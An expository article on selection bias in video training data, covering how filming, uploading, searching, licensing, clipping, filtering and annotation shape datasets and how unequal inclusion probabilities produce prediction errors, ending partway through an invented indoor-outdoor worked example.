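# Selection bias in the training data of video models and the errors it causes

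## What selection bias means for a model trained on video

Selection bias in video training data is a systematic difference between the training videos and the videos a model has to work on, caused by how videos got into the training set. Suppose a recogniser, a program that names the action in a clip, is trained on sports footage in which soccer fields appear almost only with soccer. Given a clip of a person throwing a frisbee on a soccer field, it will probably output "playing soccer". *ALBAR* (Fioresi, Dave and Shah, 2025) uses this example to introduce a training method against such errors, but reports no test of that exact clip.

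Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, measured the same kind of mistake. They tested models on composite videos, in which a person cut out of one clip is pasted onto the background of another. A standard classifier named the person's action in 11.7% of the videos and the action that belonged to the background in 26.2%. CLIP, a model that matches single images with text, gave the background's label for 89.1% of the people pasted into a weather-forecast studio. It never gave the background's label when the background came from a clarinet clip, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the variety of places in which people play the clarinet. In such cases, every label in the training footage may be correct, but the footage lacks clips of activities outside their usual places.

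### The basic terms

The *target population* is the set of all videos the model is meant to work on. For a fall detector in care homes, that is every clip its cameras will ever record, including those shot at night or with a sofa in the way. The dataset is the much smaller set of videos that were collected. Each video in the target population has some chance of entering the dataset, called its *inclusion probability*. If that chance were the same for every video, there would be no selection bias.

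Events rarely have an equal chance of entering a video dataset. SAYCam is a collection of head-camera recordings from three children, and *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) uses 194 hours of it, all from one child, to train a video encoder. Each child wore the camera for about two hours a week, and the collectors encouraged families to record one hour at a fixed time and the other at a random time. An event in the fixed hour was nearly certain to be recorded. If a child is awake for a hundred hours a week, an event in any other hour had about a one in a hundred chance, and events in the lives of children outside the study had no chance.

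The *collected subclass* is the part of the target population that the dataset covers. It usually cuts across class labels such as "playing soccer". *SC3-Eval* (2026) trains a video generator to evaluate robot control programs, and its collected subclass is 381 hours of a robot clearing tables in one physical scene, with twelve categories of object, putting utensils in the utensil bin and trash in the trash can. The collected subclass of videos gathered from the web usually can't be described this exactly, because nobody recorded the attributes that would define it.

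An input is *in-distribution* if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, such as a new recording of the same robot doing the same job in the same place. It is *out-of-distribution* if it comes from a different one. SC3-Eval includes an out-of-distribution test that swaps the destinations of the trash and the utensils. A difference in proportions is also enough to make the distributions different. For example, night scenes might make up one per cent of the training clips but half of the clips the model is given in use.

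### What counts as an error

An *action recogniser* picks one label for a video from a fixed list, such as the 400 actions in Kinetics-400, a widely used collection of short clips of people doing things. It makes an error when it picks the wrong label.

A *video-language model* takes a clip and a question and answers in words. Zhou and colleagues gave their composites to one such model, InternVL3, and asked which of five actions the clip showed. The largest version they tried, with 78 billion parameters, chose the background's action more often (48.4% of cases) than the person's (45.7%). The standard classifier did worse on the same five-way question, choosing the background's action in 55.4% of cases and the person's in 35.8%.

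A *generator* produces video from a text prompt or opening frames. People call it a *world model* when it predicts how a scene will develop, often in response to an action such as a robot's movement. A scene may have many acceptable continuations, so the generator makes an error when it produces an implausible one. Suppose the SC3-Eval generator received the arm movements that carry a spoon to the trash can, but showed the spoon landing in the utensil bin. Anyone who judged the robot's control program by that video would judge it wrongly.

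### Defects that are not selection bias

*Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) notes that writers on image benchmarks have used "bias" for many situations, including incorrect or inconsistent labelling. Label errors affect videos already in the dataset, such as a rugby clip labelled as soccer, and a careful annotator can correct them. Relabelling can't correct selection bias, because it can't add clips that nobody collected.

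Random sampling noise is the chance difference between a finite sample and its source. Collecting more videos by the same process reduces this noise but not selection bias. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a network to tell apart three sets of images drawn at random from a single photo collection, so the sets differed only by chance. When the sets were small enough, the network memorised which set each image came from, but on new images it scored about 33%, the same as guessing.

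Selection bias is also distinct from social prejudice in the loose sense. Liu and He illustrate the difference with a dataset of indoor furniture, which is mostly free of social bias but extremely unrepresentative of the world. The two overlap when the people left out of a dataset belong to a particular social group. *Assessing Dataset Bias in Computer Vision* (Deviyani, 2022), an undergraduate project report, explains selection bias with such a case, in which a face recogniser trained mainly on images of white men is less accurate for everyone else.

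### Why a held-out test set cannot reveal it

Developers normally set aside part of their data before training and test the model on it afterwards. This detects memorisation but not selection bias, because the test clips were selected in the same way as the training clips. If the collection contains no clips of frisbee players on soccer fields, the test set does not either, so the score does not reflect the recogniser's errors on them.

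*SAM-VTP* (2026), on finding ground that a robot can drive over, uses 136 simulated drives through 24 environments and holds out 22 drives for testing. It splits the drives within each environment, so the test drives are new to the model but their environments all appear in training. Similarly, *Render the Robot, Generate the World* (2026) describes its test split as covering new robot trajectories "within familiar environment distributions". Both designs are reasonable. Their scores estimate how the model performs on the collected subclass, and are misleading only if readers take them as estimates for the target population.

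To learn how a model handles the kinds of video its training data left out, one needs videos that were selected differently. Fioresi and colleagues describe the standard setup as two test sets, one from the training distribution and one from outside it. The easiest source for the second set is a dataset that somebody else collected.

### Naming the dataset, and testing on another one

Computer vision researchers began studying selection bias seriously in 2011, with still images. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros took 1,000 images from each of twelve well-known datasets and trained a simple classifier to identify which dataset an image came from. If all twelve had been fair samples of the same visual world, the classifier could have done no better than guessing. It got 39% right, against 8% for guessing. Differences in subject matter explain some of this, since some datasets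 contained more city streets and others more single objects. But when the task was limited to cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, the classifier still got 61% right, against 20% for guessing.

They also trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another. For deciding whether an image contains a car, average precision (a ranking score with a maximum of 100) averaged 53.4 when the training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5 when they did not. But some datasets were much easier than others, so a classifier for people trained on ImageNet scored 20.7 on ImageNet and an average of 33.9 on the other datasets. Whether or not the score falls between datasets, the result therefore reflects both selection and the difficulty of the test.

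Torralba and Efros attributed the losses to selection bias, capture bias, negative-set bias and inconsistent labels. They use "selection bias" narrowly, to mean that a dataset is weighted toward certain kinds of image, such as street scenes or whatever a keyword search returns. Capture bias comes from photographers' habits. For example, nearly all the mugs that an image search returned had the handle on the right. Negative-set bias concerns the examples of what an object is not. A car detector trained on few examples of other things may mistake many things for cars. The score of a detector trained on one dataset fell from 67.6 to 53.8 when they drew the car-free test images from all six datasets. Capture and negative-set bias both depend on which pictures exist and which ones someone included in the dataset, so they are also selection bias in the wider sense.

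Larger, web-scale collections still have this problem. Liu and He repeated the naming test on three of them, YFCC, CC and DataComp, using a modern neural network. The network correctly identified the source of new images 84.7% of the time. Guessing would give 33.3%, and twenty researchers with machine-learning backgrounds averaged 45.4%.

Researchers disagree about what the network had picked up. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that it was largely image resolution. Typical image sizes differ across the three collections, and shrinking all the images to one size leaves traces of the original size. They gave networks trained on the naming task meaningless computer-made textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp. The networks assigned between 746 and 831 of every 1,000 to DataComp. They then used a general-purpose image encoder to group the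 real images by content, without dataset labels, and the groups matched the true sources only 47% of the time.

That is a serious objection to reading 84.7% as a measure of how much the content differs, but some difference remains. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, replaced each image with a one-sentence machine-written caption, and a classifier could identify the source from the captions alone 63.8% of the time. Resolution is unlikely to explain that result, because a caption contains no pixels. The grouping method may also underestimate the difference, because sorting images by topic would barely register two collections that cover the same topics in quite different proportions. Both teams describe similar contents, with YFCC leaning towards the outdoors and DataComp towards product pictures or digital graphics. The content therefore differs,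 but by less than the headline accuracy implies. Zeng and colleagues also trained a separate image generator on each collection. A classifier could identify the source collection of the *generated* images 77.6% of the time, nearly as often as for the originals (82.0%).

The naming test only compares datasets with one another. Two datasets that share the same gap look alike, even if neither resembles the target population, and a better classifier doesn't remove this limit.

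Testing a model on a dataset other than the one it was trained on comes closer to what a user cares about, and performance drops there too. Liu and He found that on each of six image collections, the model trained on that collection did best. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) reports sharp drops for object detectors even when only the labels that both datasets share are counted.

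Results for video are more mixed. *CoCoVideo* (2026) observes that most work on detecting AI-generated video trains and tests on a single benchmark. When it tested detectors on other collections, one correctly identified 84.8% of the real videos but only 23.6% of the fakes. *Otter* (2025), by contrast, swapped two very different action datasets between training and testing, and its own method and three rivals lost only one to three points. This was a few-shot setting, in which the model receives one or five labelled examples of each new action before answering, so it has some information about the new data. *TTA-Vid* (2026) adapted a version of InternVL3 to one benchmark at a time and found that its accuracy on the others stayed mostly stable. A short round of narrow training presumably does less harm to a model that has already learned from a very broad corpus.

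Some performance gaps between video datasets have causes other than the choice of videos. *Understanding the Performance Plateau in Text-to-Video Retrieval* (2026), which covers finding a clip that matches a written description, also found marked losses on unfamiliar datasets. The losses shrank when the same training videos were given more captions each.

### What video adds

Video data can be unrepresentative in how things move, as well as in subject, setting, lighting and angle. *Punching Bag vs. Punching Person* (2025) tested whether models recognise familiar motions in unfamiliar contexts, and accuracy dropped for every model. The choice of dataset can also affect which parts of a video a model relies on. In *Video Understanding by Design* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues trained one architecture separately on three video datasets and mapped which parts of the same cooking clip each version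 relied on. The version trained on Kinetics-600 relied on the ginger and garlic lying around, the one trained on Something-Something V2 on the path of the knife, and the one trained on EPIC-KITCHENS-100 on the hand on the knife. One clip proves little, but only the training data differed between the versions.

Models usually train on short windows cut from longer recordings, and this cutting also biases the data. Render the Robot, Generate the World cuts some of its sources into 3.2-second windows. Demonstrations that are too short contribute fewer clips, so quick actions carry less weight than slow ones. The viewpoint can also move during a recording, so cameras on a tripod, a child's forehead and a robot's wrist record different sequences of views of the same event. Most published video has also been edited to keep successful attempts and remove the waiting around them. A generator trained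 on it has little footage of the dull or failed stretches that make up most of real time.

Collection time also limits the variety of video data, since recording an hour of video takes at least an hour of somebody's time. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so the amount of video is a poor guide to its variety. At 20 frames a second, the 381 hours used for SC3-Eval contain about 27 million frames per camera, all of one scene. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) examined OXE, the largest open collection of robot data, which pools recordings from many separate projects. It found little diversity within each project's data and traced this mainly to constraints on how such data is collected. Pooling did not close the gaps between projects, whose data remained separate, whereas ordinary image datasets overlap.

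## How collection choices decide which videos enter a dataset

A scene has to pass about seven steps before a model trains on a video of it. Somebody films it and uploads the recording. A search query finds the video, and its licence and file format permit its use. Software then cuts it into clips, automatic filters keep some of them, and annotators accept some of those. The inclusion probability is the product of the chances at each step, so small differences compound. If a brightly lit kitchen scene has a 50% chance at every step and a dimly lit one has 40%, the bright scene is almost five times as likely to reach the dataset.

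Some exclusions are deliberate. When collecting training data for Cosmos-Predict2.5, a video generator meant for robotics and self-driving cars, NVIDIA left out cartoons and video games because they don't follow real physics (*World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI*, 2025). Other exclusions result from convenience, as when collectors take everything from one platform, search in one language or recruit people who live near a university. Still others result from habits that nobody thinks of as choices, such as filming in daylight or stopping the camera when an attempt fails. The paper describing a dataset usually reports the deliberate exclusions but usually omits these habits, because the collectors are unaware of them.

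### Filming

Most events are never filmed. People who film tend to pick a moment with enough light, hold the camera at a comfortable height and put the subject in the middle of the frame. Footage alone rarely shows how strong these habits are, but photographs often include a record of the camera's settings, which researchers have used to measure one habit in detail.

Tsotsos, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019), in *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision*, examined the camera settings behind COCO and VOC2007, two standard image collections drawn from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They recovered settings for 59% of COCO's training images and 31% of VOC2007's images. Exposure times clustered around a sixtieth of a second. Nearly 90% of the COCO images combined a very short exposure with an ISO value (the sensor's sensitivity to light) of 800 or less. The team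 also calculated how bright each scene was, assuming that the photograph was properly exposed. In COCO's training set, 61% of the images with recovered settings came from scenes brighter than about 5,000 lux. Only 12% came from scenes at or below 320 lux, which includes most homes after dark.

The team then ran four object detectors trained on COCO on test images from the same collection, grouped by camera settings. Precision was steady for the common settings but varied widely for the rare ones. The rare groups held few images, and the objects in them may also have differed, so this result can't be attributed to the settings alone. Wu and Tsotsos avoided that problem in an earlier experiment, which the paper also describes. They photographed five objects at seven light levels with 64 camera configurations, giving every combination equal weight. The accuracy of the detectors they tested still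 depended heavily on both light and settings.

Tsotsos and colleagues also argue that older, hand-designed vision methods lost to learned ones partly because the images in standard datasets were taken with camera settings that don't suit the older methods. They infer this from how little the settings used in the datasets overlap with those that suit the older methods, and did not rerun the competitions to test it.

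Two members of the team, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025), later repeated the survey on a larger scale in *SNAP*. They examined thirteen datasets containing more than a billion images and found usable camera settings for 44.7 million. Cameras on automatic had taken between 50% and 80% of the images, mostly in well-lit places. ImageNet was also biased by age, since most of its pictures date from before 2009, and the classifiers trained on it did badly on pictures from modern phones.

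Both surveys cover still images, but video probably has an even narrower range. A camera recording 30 frames a second can't normally expose a frame for longer than a thirtieth of a second, which rules out the long exposures that photographers use at night. Video shot in the dark is therefore often murky or grainy, and more likely to fail later quality filters.

### Uploading

Footage that stays on a phone or a security system's hard disk almost never enters a public dataset. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, measured how far datasets depend on what people upload. Their audit covered 3,916 public datasets, including 104 video datasets released between 2009 and 2024 that total 1.13 million hours. They collected candidates from online catalogues, survey lists and workshop proceedings, and asked experts what was missing.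 To qualify, a video dataset needed a publication, many citations or at least 100 downloads. Researchers then traced each dataset by hand through repositories, websites and papers to its original sources.

YouTube supplied 71% of the video data. Films, the photo site Flickr, the picture agency Getty and hand-curated material supplied far less. Newer collections use similar sources. *SymphoMotion* (2026), on controlling camera and object motion in generated video, started from a million clips from YouTube and the stock-video sites Mixkit, Pexels and Pixabay. Such sites over-represent whatever people like to post. In *Summer-22B*, a report on training a generator on about 50 million clips, Ryu and Han (2026) single out the "talking head", a person speaking to the camera, and say that other developers have widely reported the same excess.

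The audit's figures on geography are starker. Organisations based in North America and Europe had released 60% of the video hours, while those based in Africa and South America had released less than 0.2%. Longpre and colleagues also calculated a Gini coefficient of 0.74 for video, on a scale of inequality from 0 (all countries contribute equally) to 1 (one country contributes everything), and found no statistically significant change since 2013. But the audit assigned each dataset to the country where its creators had their headquarters, so a collection of Nairobi street scenes released by a California laboratory would count as American. The figures therefore show who decides what to collect and are only indirect evidence of who appears on screen. They also exclude the private collections used to train most commercial generators.

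### Searching

*The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (Kay and colleagues, 2017) describes how Kinetics-400, the collection of action clips introduced earlier, was built by searching for class names. The researchers started with a list of 400 actions, such as "climbing tree", and looked for YouTube videos with matching titles. To find the action in a long video, they used image classifiers trained on pictures from Google Image Search, and cut out about ten seconds around a high-scoring frame. Crowd workers then confirmed that the action was visible. Each action has at least 400 clips, each from a different video.

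This search finds a video only if its uploader named the action in the title. If somebody throws a frisbee on a soccer field at a birthday party, the title will probably mention the birthday instead, and the search will miss the video. It also misses most videos with titles in other languages. The image classifiers narrow the selection further because they favour frames that look like typical pictures of the action, such as abseiling down a cliff.

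Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Representation Bias in Action Recognition*, found direct evidence of this narrowing in Kinetics-400. They ran an automatic scene classifier over its roughly 240,000 training videos. Most of the abseiling videos fell into a handful of scene categories, and the rest were spread thinly across many others. They then went back to YouTube, searched for actions together with unusual scenes, and checked the results by eye. This gave them around ten videos for each of 104 Kinetics actions, which shows that more specific queries could find such videos on YouTube.

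Searching for images instead of videos gives an even narrower selection of scenes. Duan and colleagues measured the variety of scenes within each action by entropy, which is higher when examples spread more evenly over more kinds of scene. The average was 3.02 for Kinetics and 2.79 for images collected from Google.

Developers of video generators want their datasets to cover more than 400 actions, so they search more broadly. Ryu and Han composed queries from many subject areas and then balanced the results to match a target vocabulary. The choice of vocabulary is an assumption about the content of the videos, although they describe their approach as free of such assumptions. They do not disclose their queries or sources. To influence who appears in the videos, they also used very short machine-written captions to find clips with a man or a woman as the subject. They sampled men and women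 in equal numbers and capped these clips at 20% of the dataset.

Other teams restrict the topic from the start. *MEV* (2026), a dataset for generating long unbroken shots that contain several events, took only YouTube videos that show human motion, such as sport, cooking and do-it-yourself work, to avoid the noise of an indiscriminate crawl. The restriction is sensible for that purpose, but a generator trained only on *MEV* would have seen few scenes without people.

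### Filming to order

Collectors can have people film new videos for a dataset instead of searching for uploaded ones. Goyal and colleagues (2017) did this for Something-Something, introduced in *The "Something Something" Video Database for Learning and Evaluating Visual Common Sense*. They gave crowd workers short templates, such as "Putting [something] next to [something]". Each worker acted out a template with objects of their own choice, filmed it and filled in the blanks. The first version had 108,499 clips, each a few seconds long, covering 174 templates. The second version has 220,847 clips.

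Because workers perform the same action with many different objects, the objects are weaker clues to the action than they are in Kinetics. The list of templates also includes failures, such as trying to attach one thing to another when it doesn't stick, which are mostly missing from published video. But the dataset is still mostly limited to small actions that one person can perform with household objects in front of a camera. Everyone on screen is a crowd worker following an instruction, so the videos don't show people going about their daily lives.

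Ego4D is a collection of first-person video from people recruited to film their ordinary lives with head-mounted cameras. In total, 931 people at 74 locations in nine countries recorded 3,670 hours (Grauman et al., *Ego4D*, 2022). The partner institutions found participants through advertisements, community notice boards and word of mouth. Most of the activity is unscripted, so the footage includes stretches of daily life that few people would post online.

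The Ego4D team openly described the biases in its data collection. Most of the camera wearers lived in cities or college towns. Much of the filming took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the dataset has plenty of cooking, cleaning and crafts but few large public events. The cameras' batteries could not last a whole day, and the wearers tended to record when they were doing something. Battery life is easy to overlook as a source of selection bias because it seems unrelated to content.

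When companies pay people to film chores or factory work for robot training, recruitment and pay both affect what the dataset contains. A company that seeks the cheapest labour will film the kitchens and tools of places where labour is cheap, even if it plans to sell its robots elsewhere. If it pays only for clean demonstrations, a worker who drops a plate has a reason to start again, and the training data will contain few dropped plates. Households that don't want a camera in the home will be missing from the data at any rate of pay.

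### Licences and files

Much of the footage that a search finds is legally restricted. Longpre and colleagues found that the datasets' own licences barred commercial use for 33% of the video hours. When they traced the hours to their sources, they found that 99% carried some restriction of that kind. YouTube's terms of service, for example, prohibit outside parties from crawling the site, even when the uploader has chosen a permissive licence. Longpre and colleagues leave open whether such terms are enforceable. Content creators have sued NVIDIA and OpenAI over the use of YouTube videos.

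A developer who obeyed every restriction would have little left except stock footage, staged material and video they had filmed themselves. This would replace one bias with another, because stock footage is steady, well lit and attractive. Licences also limit what a team can share. *Sekai2* (2026), which presents a dataset for models that simulate exploring a place, processed 119 hours of panoramic video but could release only about 20. Anyone who trains on the public version therefore uses a different set of videos from the one the paper describes.

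File requirements affect which people and places appear in a dataset. *AlayaWorld* (2026), a report on an interactive world model, admits only clips that are at least three seconds long, have a resolution of at least 720p, run at 24 to 65 frames a second and use one of three common video formats. *MEV* sets the same minimum resolution. Such rules exclude old recordings, and they probably exclude videos from cheap phones and slow connections more often than videos from expensive equipment.

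Aspect ratio can also decide whether a video is included. *SyncVid* (2026), a benchmark for generating synchronised videos of one scene, keeps only clips that are wider than they are tall, which excludes anything filmed on a phone held upright. According to the paper, this is because none of the models it compares was trained to handle upright or square footage. The benchmark therefore leaves out the same formats that were missing from the models' training data.

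### Cutting into clips

Most generators train on single continuous shots, because sudden cuts in the training clips would teach them to jump between scenes. Ryu and Han took videos that typically ran 10 to 20 minutes and split them at scene changes into clips of 3 to 30 seconds. NVIDIA discarded clips shorter than five seconds and kept clips of up to a minute.

Length limits exclude fast-cut videos as well as quick actions, so a music video that cuts every two seconds contributes nothing. They also break up slow processes. A loaf of bread takes an hour to rise and bake, so no single clip can show the whole process at normal speed. The training data may include the dough and the finished loaf in different clips but never show one turning into the other. Time-lapse footage can show all of it, and Ryu and Han accept such footage as long as the scene changes gradually.

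### Automatic filters

Filters remove more clips than any other step that developers report. Common filters score how attractive a clip looks, how much motion it contains and how much text it shows.

An aesthetic filter is a model that predicts how highly people would rate a picture. *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025), a report on a low-cost video generator, describes a common version that scores a clip's first, middle and last frames and averages the results. *SpatialVID* (2025), a video dataset with information on camera position and depth, used the same method and discarded clips that scored below 4 out of 10. These scores reflect the taste of the people who rated the pictures, and they don't measure movement because the model looks at frames one at a time. *JoyAI-Video-Edit* (2026), on real-time video editing, warns that aesthetic filtering may favour static videos and adds a motion filter to compensate.

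Motion filters usually have a lower and an upper limit. *Goku* (2025), which describes a family of image and video generators, estimates how far pixels move from frame to frame and rejects clips at both extremes. The lower limit removes slide shows, but it can also remove footage of a sleeping child or a person waiting for a bus. The upper limit removes some fast sport. Ryu and Han also consider the pattern of movement. They classify tracking shots as good and clips in which the whole picture shifts together in changing directions as bad, because such shifts usually mean the camera was shaky. This rule penalizes footage shot while running or climbing stairs.

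NVIDIA removed near-static videos from its robot footage and sped up those in which the robot moved very slowly. This makes the pace more consistent, but the sped-up videos no longer show the robots' real speed.

Text filters are meant to remove videos with subtitles, watermarks and title cards. *Open-Sora* (2024), the predecessor of *Open-Sora 2.0*, lists news broadcasts and advertisements as unwanted. *Goku* set a strict limit for clips of about 480 by 864 pixels, discarding any in which the largest block of text covered more than 2% of the frame. A shop sign or the front of a bus can easily fill that area, which is roughly 91 by 91 pixels. A filter that measures only area can't distinguish such a sign from a subtitle.

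Some teams also filter by brightness, which adds to the bias from photographers' habits. *SpatialVID* drops clips whose average brightness is below 20 or above 140 on a scale of 0 to 255. This removes many night scenes as too dark and sunlit snowfields as too bright.

Sekai2 reports counts for the separate filtering stages of its main collection, which began with 173,303 clips. A combined filter for motion and media quality kept 82%, and removing duplicates kept 94% of those. The text filter was the strictest stage, keeping only 66% of what remained. A separate check on whether software could reliably track the camera's position kept 82% of the clips it was applied to. In total, 74,603 clips, or 43%, passed every stage and had a valid caption. If the text filter rejects clips based on how much of the frame text covers, as Goku's does, it may have removed a larger share of clips of shopping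 streets than of parks. Sekai2 also adds 5,608 clips with little motion from a separate selection, which partly makes up for the clips a motion filter removes.

For the latest version of its Cosmos model, NVIDIA made over six billion clips from 35 million hours of raw video. It filtered them for aesthetics, motion, text, technical quality and editing artefacts, in that order, then used a vision-language model to look for remaining defects. NVIDIA reports only the overall share of clips that passed, which was about 4%. The figure for the previous version was 30%, which suggests that the new filters reject most of the clips the old ones would have kept.

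Overall survival rates differ widely. The figures for *SymphoMotion* include a manual check, and those for *VidaForge* (2026), an open system for preparing video training data, include duplicate removal.

| Dataset | Clips at the start | Clips kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SymphoMotion* | 1 million | 25,000 | 2.5% |
| NVIDIA | over 6 billion | about 200 million | about 4% |
| *Sekai2*, main collection | 173,303 | 74,603 | 43% |
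| *VidaForge* | 716,000 | 352,000 | 49% |

Keeping a low share of clips doesn't by itself mean a stronger bias. SymphoMotion started with a broad crawl and selected for clips in which both the camera and an object move. Removing 96% of clips at random would introduce no bias, but if 5% of the clips were filmed at night, removing only those would create a serious gap.

Developers can also choose opposite filters. NVIDIA excluded video games, but 124,116 of AlayaWorld's 222,147 clips are recordings of games, because games offer precise control over the camera. AlayaWorld limits how many people may appear in the foreground and how much of the screen they may fill, while NVIDIA's special collection on human movement required people in more than 40% of a clip's frames. Each rule suits its purpose, but a developer who uses the dataset for another purpose still gets clips selected for the original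 one.

### Annotators

People, or models used in their place, often make the final decision about which clips to keep. For *SymphoMotion*, five computer-vision researchers reviewed about 35,000 clips in 120 person-hours (roughly twelve seconds per clip) and rejected nearly 30% of them. They judged picture quality, consistency of motion and whether the geometry looked plausible. For JoyAI-Video-Edit's best training data, people removed clips with implausible motion or apparent violations of physics.

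Such a review catches defects, including fake or corrupted footage that software has missed. But a reviewer with twelve seconds will also tend to reject clips that are merely unfamiliar or hard to make out, such as those showing an odd tool or a magic trick. The confirmation step in Kinetics similarly favors clips in which the action is obvious. If a climber is abseiling down a distant rock face and appears only as a speck, workers who can't see the action won't confirm it.

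### Why developers collect this way

No list of the world's video exists, so nobody can draw a random sample of it. Most video is private, and using it would require consent from the owner and often from everyone who appears in it. Copyright rules out much of the rest. Even video that is free to download is expensive to process. Ryu and Han estimate that their whole project cost about $300,000, half of it for computing, and say that preparing the data took most of the effort. One large processing run used 200 graphics processors for about 100 hours.

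A random sample of video might not make good training material. Much of it would probably come from security cameras pointed at empty corridors, and a model would learn little from many hours of such footage. Deliberate selection can also improve coverage. For its driving data, NVIDIA sampled 3.1 million clips from its own much larger collection to match a target mix of weather, light, traffic and road types, including rare cases such as tunnels and tollbooths. A survey statistician would do something similar, but this approach depends on owning a fleet of cars that record everything, and the regions NVIDIA gives as examples are the USA and Europe.

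Filtering also has some measured benefit. *VidaForge* sorted 716,000 clips by whether they passed its filters and duplicate checks, then trained two kinds of model from scratch on different selections. It used a small version of Wan 2.1, a text-to-video generator, and V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting hidden parts of a video. When the models were shown 290,000 different clips twice, the accepted clips gave slightly better average results than a random selection of the same size. The generator scored 59.74 against 59.48 on VBench, a standard test of generated video, and V-JEPA 2 reached 15.7% against 15.3% accuracy on Something-Something. The generator's gain is smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

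Using a wider variety of clips helped more. When the team used 580,000 different clips once each, half of which the filters had rejected, the generator scored 60.64 and V-JEPA 2 reached 16.3%. Both models scored higher with the mixed data than with the accepted clips alone in all three runs, and the generator even had a higher average score for aesthetic quality. On a map of the clips by content, the accepted and rejected clips were concentrated in different regions, which suggests the mixed data helped because the filters had removed subject matter along with poor pictures.

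The experiment covers only the early part of training, when the generator could not yet reliably produce coherent video, and its filtered dataset was so small that the model had to be trained on each clip twice. A company with 200 million clips left after filtering may not have to repeat any of them, so strict filtering may harm its model less. Its dataset would still lack whatever subject matter the filters remove.

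## How unequal selection becomes prediction error

The effect of unequal inclusion probabilities follows from one line of probability theory. Let x be a video and y the correct answer about it, such as the name of the action or what happens next. Let S = 1 mean that the video entered the dataset, and let P(A | B) be the probability of A given B. The target population then has the distribution P(x, y), and the dataset has the distribution P(x, y | S = 1).

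There are two ways to write the probability that a video has content x and answer y and also enters the dataset. One is P(S = 1) × P(x, y | S = 1), and the other is P(x, y) × P(S = 1 | x, y). Setting them equal and dividing by P(S = 1) gives

P(x, y | S = 1) = P(S = 1 | x, y) × P(x, y) / P(S = 1)

Each kind of video's share of the dataset is therefore its share of the target population multiplied by the ratio of its inclusion probability to the average. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) inverts this formula to recover the population from the dataset. How much harm the scaling does depends on what determines the inclusion probability.

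### Selection by input

If inclusion depends only on the video, then P(S = 1 | x, y) = P(S = 1 | x). The factor cancels for any given video, so P(y | x, S = 1) = P(y | x). Selection changes the mix of videos but not the correct answer for each one, which is the definition of covariate shift. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) define one type of selection bias this way in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*.

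A brightness filter, for example, makes dark clips rare, but a dark clip of somebody falling still shows a fall. The model makes errors on dark clips because training minimises the average error over the dataset, and mistakes on rare clips hardly affect that average.

### Selection by outcome

When selection also depends on the outcome, it distorts the probabilities a model learns. In an invented example, one skateboarding stunt in five succeeds, and skaters upload half of their successes but only 2% of their failures. Of every 1,000 attempts, they upload 100 successes and 16 failures, so 86% of the uploaded attempts succeed. A model trained on these videos to predict the outcome from the run-up will learn a success rate of 86% instead of 20%.

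Robot training data has a similar skew. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *MiraBench* that it consists mostly of successful demonstrations, with failures sparse, filtered out or absent. They altered successful robot actions so that they should fail, for instance by opening the gripper too early, and checked whether world models still predicted success. They call this error optimism bias and found it across the 12 model configurations they tested. They suspect that the training data causes it, but comparing finished models can't isolate the data as the cause.

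In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the suspicion by changing the training data. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations, carried them out in simulation or on a real robot arm to see which ones failed, and trained existing models further on the results. The real arm's task was to pick up a cup and place it. For each failing action on that arm, they compared the predicted video with recordings of a success and a failure. After further training on successes alone, 27 of 30 predictions were closer to the success. When the training also included the altered actions, the number fell to 10 for one model and 12 for another.

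In LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated tasks, the model also gives each action a success score between 0 and 1. After further training on the standard data, it scored 79.55% of the failing actions above 0.5. Training with the altered actions lowered this to 30.17%, although the average over four training runs was 37.9%. The share of successful actions that the model scored as failures also rose, from 31% to 38%.

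Not every kind of failure helped. Xu and colleagues compared their altered actions with the same number of failures from a robot's own fresh attempts. Training on the altered actions produced a gap of 0.124 between the average scores of successful and failing actions, against 0.014 for the fresh failures. They point out that a model trained on only one action from each starting scene can fit its data without learning what a different action would have done. The training data needs to include both successes and failures from the same starting scene.

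The model's inputs determine whether a dataset like this has selection by outcome or by input. A skater may land or fall after the same run-up, so if the model receives only the run-up, leaving out the falls makes it overestimate the chance of landing. A robot world model also receives the robot's movements, which largely determine the outcome. Leaving out the failures then mostly removes the movements that cause them, and the model has to predict outcomes for inputs missing from its training data.

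### Inputs that had no chance of inclusion

If an input has zero probability of inclusion, the formula gives zero for that input in the dataset, however common it is in the population. Two populations that differ only in videos that nobody could have collected therefore produce the same data, and no method that uses only those data can distinguish them.

*Fighting Selection Bias in Statistical Learning* (Clémençon, Laforgue and Vogel, 2022) analyzes what happens when developers combine several biased image collections. They can't estimate the target distribution for kinds of images that none of the collections contains. Even collections that together cover every kind of image are not enough if they don't overlap. For example, developers with one dataset of kitchens and another of streets can't tell from the data how common kitchens are relative to streets.

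If a tenth of the videos a model is used on are of a kind that nobody could collect, and the model is wrong on 5% of the rest, its overall error rate is between 4.5% and 14.5%. The lower figure assumes it is right on every video of the uncollected kind, and the higher figure assumes it is wrong on all of them.

### An invented example: indoor and outdoor clips

The numbers in this example are invented. A recogniser trains on a dataset of 95% indoor clips and 5% outdoor clips. It is wrong on 5% of indoor clips and 40% of outdoor clips. Its users film half of their clips outdoors.

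| | Indoor | Outdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the dataset | 95% | 5% |
| Share of the clips met in use | 50% | 50% |
| Error rate | 5% | 40% |
| Importance weight | 0.526 | 10 |

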